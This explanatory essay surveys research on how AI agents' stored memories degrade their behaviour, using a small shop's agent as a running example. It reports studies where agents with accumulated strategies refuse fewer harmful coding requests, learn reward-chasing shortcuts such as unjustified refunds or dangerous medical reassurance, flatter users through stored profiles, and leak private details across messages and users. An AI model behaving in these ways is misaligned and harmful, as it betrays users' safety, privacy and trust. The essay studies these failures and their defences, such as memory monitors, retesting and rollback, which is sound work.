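Memory can also change which requests an agent refuses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes an agent picks up while improving itself. The researchers gave a coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of ordinary software problems and had it write down the strategies it learned. Then they asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully complied.

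The model's weights hadn't changed, so the text in its context must have caused the difference. But the baseline had no memory, so the comparison can't show whether the strategies themselves caused the damage or any long block of coding advice would have.

A second experiment is closer to the shop's problem. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, followed by a request where the same shortcut would hurt the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent whose earlier patients had liked reassurance advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average with these histories, and never without them. The histories were written to encourage the shortcut, so a typical agent's records would probably mislead it less often.

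The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then worsened sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A shop that checked its agent once a quarter could miss such a change for weeks.

Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

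Results with newer models are mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a later version of the memory test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, in reasoning mode, gave no unsafe responses with or without memory. So at least on that test, a model can accumulate records of past successes without this kind of decline.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found safety failures in Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent was a fictional user's personal assistant, with 89 files of emails, finances, health records and other data. It first worked through tasks in which ordinary feedback could lead it to revise its instructions, its handling of memory or its skills. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave safety tests to both the agent and a copy that had never revised anything. In one example, a change that had helped with an earlier task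 led the agent to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need, while the unrevised copy kept it private.

The self-revising agents completed more tasks than their twins in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they also had safety failures that the twins avoided. This is partly because Das and colleagues searched for such failures. They started with tests that the twin passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that only the revised agent failed. Their results show that useful updates can cause later failures, but not how often this happens in normal use. They also found that monitoring the agent's written reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

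### Do stored profiles make assistants too agreeable?

Many chat assistants add a short profile of the user to every conversation. If Joan once told the shop's agent that expensive pans always last longer, her profile might include that belief. When she later asks which of two pans is more durable, the agent may just confirm what she already thinks instead of comparing the pans, a failure researchers call sycophancy.

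Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models for sycophancy and for using stored details where they were irrelevant. A third set of questions checked whether the models used memories that did matter. Each profile held between 4 and 16 facts. These are the failure rates for four of the models and the median for all 18:

| Model | Sycophancy | Irrelevant memories | Missed useful memories |
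|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These rates are far higher than a user would see in everyday conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find profiles and questions that made models fail. For the first two columns, they also ran each question three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. A question that gets a bad answer 22% of the time would fail this test 53% of the time.

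In the controls, removing the profiles substantially reduced sycophancy, and swapping profiles between questions cut their irrelevant use by a factor of 2 to 12. The stored facts therefore caused much of the trouble, though models are somewhat sycophantic without them.

Showing the model fewer memories doesn't solve the problem. When the program included only memories whose similarity to the question was at least 60%, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14% and irrelevant use of memories from 50% to zero. But the models failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having a second model choose the memories interfered less with the use of helpful ones but left sycophancy almost unchanged. The best balance came from an automatically optimised prompt with instructions to judge each memory's relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

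Preferences can cause similar trouble when an agent writes to somebody else. If the shop's owner likes jokes in her daily summary, the agent shouldn't put them in a claim to the courier. *BenchPreS* tests whether models set aside a stored preference when it doesn't fit, and finds that the models that follow preferences most strongly are also the most likely to apply them where they don't belong.

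### Testing an agent with a full memory

Developers often test a model's safety with an empty memory, even though it will have saved memories when people use it. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied would have passed a refusal test given before it saved its strategies.

An increase in an agent's mistakes over time doesn't show that memory caused them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with memory through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its mistakes accumulated, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron's collapse approached.

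They therefore kept the questions the same and changed only the memory. They built a store from the first ℓ interactions, asked the agent a fixed set of questions without letting it save anything, then repeated the test with a larger store. The same model also answered each question with no memory. A harmful answer counted against the memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the harmful content matched something the agent had retrieved. The score is the share of questions where this happened:

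$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U(x, \ell)$$

*T* is the set of questions, and *U* is 1 if memory caused a violation on question *x* and 0 otherwise.

The rate generally rose as the store grew, both across eight memory designs for office assistants and in agents such as OpenClaw that keep their memory in files. Changing the order of the interactions made little difference, so the content of the store seems to matter more than its order.

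The measure counts questions where memory made a safe answer unsafe, but not the reverse, so it can't show whether memory does more harm than good. One of the two question sets consisted of questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. The other, a random sample, showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97% and 98% of the harmful cases in two tests. A program can then remove the suspect records, answer without memory or send the request for review.

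An agent also needs to be retested when its model changes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples, such as ones meant to make it more helpful, can make it worse at judging which memories to share. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is another attempt to test how small errors in memory grow into serious ones, which a test of a single fixed state can't capture.

For the shop, a simple version would be a list of about thirty requests, including an unjustified demand for a refund and a question about another customer's order. Before new notes go live, a program would give the agent these requests three times, once with the old notes, once with the new notes and once with no notes. The agent must not save anything during the test, or the test will become part of its experience.

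### Can an agent learn and keep its certificate?

A hospital or factory may need to know that the robot it uses today is the one an auditor approved. If consolidating new lessons changed the robot's certified identity, the auditor would have to approve it again each time. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes keeping consolidated facts outside the part of the system that the certificate covers.

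Their design has a manifest, a short list of what defines the agent, including its approved capabilities. The certificate depends on a hash of the manifest, a kind of digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. Past events go into a log, and a fixed program turns them into facts in a separate table:

$$M^{\text{sem}} = f(M^{\text{ep}}), \qquad h = \text{SHA256}(\text{manifest})$$

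*M*ᵉᵖ is the log, *M*ˢᵉᵐ is the table of facts, and *h* is the hash. The table might record, for example, that a robot should grip a glass cup with 25 newtons, along with a confidence score and the number of attempts behind it. *h* is not calculated from the facts, so the certificate stays the same however many the agent learns. The software still checks each action, whatever the table contains.

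In a simulation, a robot with these facts made 80% fewer failed attempts than one without them. But there were only two kinds of object, one the robot could usually pick up and one it usually couldn't, and it improved by not attempting the second kind.

An agent's behaviour can change while its certificate stays the same. Qin and colleagues accept this, and describe an agent with new facts as "operationally changed". Their consolidation only counts outcomes and averages settings, so it is less likely than a model's free-text advice to change how the agent responds to harmful requests. The agent could still learn that refunds earn good ratings. An auditor would therefore need to fingerprint the memory store as well, and record which version of it each safety test covered.

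### Private details in the wrong place

A memory can be accurate and useful and still end up in a message where it doesn't belong. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, and had models write messages on their behalf to doctors, landlords, employers and others. A man's high blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser.

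A detail counted as leaked if the model revealed it even once in any message where it didn't belong. By this measure, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the figure was 25.1%. Small risks add up quickly with repeated use. If a detail has probability *p* of slipping into any one message, its chance of getting out at least once in *n* independent messages is

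$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 1%, that chance is 87% after 200 messages.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also measured how many of the necessary details each model included:

| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, partly because it shared the least. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary details as Qwen3-32B but leaked far fewer details, so sharing less isn't the only way to leak less. Prompts that stressed privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing.

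GPT-5 also decided which details belonged in which messages, and this may have raised its own score. To limit disputes, the researchers used only cases where simulated people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy all agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports two other problems with the data: many of the memories make sense only when read together, and a large part of the published set lacks labels.

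Training can reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model leaked about 26% of details after 48 tasks, but under 5% after it was trained to distinguish suitable from unsuitable disclosures. A model that revealed nothing would score even better, so a buyer also needs to know how many necessary details the model still includes.

All of these tests involve single messages. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between two agents that each have memories and are trying to cooperate. If a supplier's agent asks the shop's agent why a pan is urgent, a helpful answer might mention the customer's hospital appointment.

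### Leaks between users of one store

The risk is greater when an agent serves many people from the same memory store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical office where the agent has saved notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication. The search works as designed and retrieves A's notes because they are the closest match, and the agent includes A's details in its reply to B.

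Removing names doesn't always prevent this. In another of their examples, an agent processes one email offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offering a colleague £25,000. It summarises them as "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. The summary also reveals both payments to anyone who knows it covers only two people.

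The shop could make the same mistake with a note such as "Cafés usually get £300 to £900 for damaged crockery", based on two cafés. Before sharing a general rule, a program should check how many different customers it is based on and drop any figure that comes from only a few. Access controls also need to apply before the search, so that the agent never receives another customer's record.

### Undoing a bad lesson

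Text memory is much easier to repair than weights. Letta's version history, for example, lets staff compare today's notes with last week's, find the line that changed and restore the old one. A developer can also restore an earlier copy of a model's weights, but that removes everything the model has learned since.

Restoring old notes doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, and it may discard good lessons from the same week. If the log still records the five-star refund as a success, the next consolidation may produce the same bad rule again. Staff should therefore correct the log as well as the rule, by changing the refund's outcome to "refund granted by mistake".

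Another option is to repair memories just before the agent uses them. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that scores each retrieved memory for risk. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrites the risky ones, keeping harmless facts and removing text that directs the agent's later behaviour. A shop using this approach should keep the originals, because staff may need them to work out what went wrong.

Repairing an agent's memory also requires finding the right memory to repair. Suppose the log shows that the agent read the note "Refunds lead to good ratings" just before it granted an unjustified refund. The note may have caused the refund, but the log doesn't prove it, because the model might have granted the refund anyway if the customer was persuasive. The agent's own explanation doesn't prove it either, since it is just more generated text.

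A better test is to repeat the conversation with and without the note *m*, many times each, because a model's answers vary:

$$\text{effect}(m) = P(\text{refund} \mid M) - P(\text{refund} \mid M \setminus \{m\})$$

If the agent grants the refund in 16 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 0.65, and the note is very probably the cause. If the rates are the same, the note may still matter, because a second note with the same message could be enough by itself, and staff would then have to remove both. The test also requires the same model, instructions and tool results as the original conversation, so the shop has to save those along with its notes.

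### One customer asks for deletion

A record is harder to delete than to correct when it has contributed to other records. The shop's rule about courier claims came from five cases, four paid and one refused. Suppose the customer in the refused case, who bought the teapot, asks the shop to delete everything it holds about her.

Only her refusal email mentions the seven-day limit, so a rule rewritten from the other four cases could lose it. But the limit is a fact about the courier, not about her. The shop can save "The courier accepts claims for seven days after delivery", with the courier's published terms as the source, then delete the refusal email with her order number in it. With good provenance, the whole job might look like this:

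| Record | With provenance | Without provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Her emails, photos and claim | Find them by customer and order number | Search for her name, and risk missing messages that don't include it |
| The summary of her case and its embedding | Delete both, using the links from the originals | The embedding may stay in the search index after the text has gone |
| The courier rule | Rewrite it from cases 1–4 and the courier's terms | Read every note and guess, or rebuild them all from the remaining cases |
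| Skills and checklists based on that rule | Follow the links and check each one | Staff may not know that they exist |
| Copies at the sister shop | Send an updated rule | Nobody knows who received the old one |
| Earlier versions and backups | Delete her details there too, or block them from being restored | A rollback may bring her records back |

If the customer with the gravy boat had asked instead, the rule would barely change. It would cite three paid claims rather than four, and the refusal would still show that a deadline exists.

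The links have to cover every source. In Qin and colleagues' system, each fact points only to the last event that contributed to it, and each consolidation reads only events since the previous one. If someone deleted an older event, the fact would keep its old value until the program rebuilt it from the beginning. A rebuild from the remaining events would give the same result every time because the program is deterministic, but a language model might change other parts of a rule while rewriting it, so staff should compare the old and new versions.

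Logs that can't be edited are good for audits, but they conflict with a customer's right to have her data deleted. Qin and colleagues use a log that programs can add to but not edit, and Kumar recommends one that nothing can alter. One solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which leaves the log intact but makes her entries unreadable.

### What the law requires

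The UK General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data. The shop would normally have a month to respond. It can keep what the law requires, such as invoices for tax, and what it needs for legal claims. The EU regulation, on which the British one is based, works in much the same way.

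Neither regulation has a special rule for records derived from other records. How a derived record is treated depends mainly on whether it is itself personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The courier's seven-day limit is not personal data, because it doesn't relate to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, if the agent concludes that the teapot customer "often reports damage late", that note is her personal data even though she never supplied it.

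The original rule falls between the two. It mentions a claim filed after nine days and cites case 5, so it probably relates to her as long as the shop can link that case to her name. Once the shop deletes the case and the reference to it, the rest of the rule may be anonymous, depending on whether anyone could still work out who she was. That would be easier if the shop sold only one teapot that month.

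It is less clear whether an organisation must recompute something it learned partly from a person's data if the result no longer identifies her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. Its opinion covered models, not agents' notes or embeddings. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete its facial-recognition models as well as users' photos, but this was part of a settlement over claims that it had misled users, not a response to one person's request.

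If the rule is stored as text, the shop can avoid this uncertainty by rewriting it from the remaining cases, which takes very little work. If the shop had instead trained a model's weights on the five cases, it might have to retrain the model from a copy made before the teapot broke.
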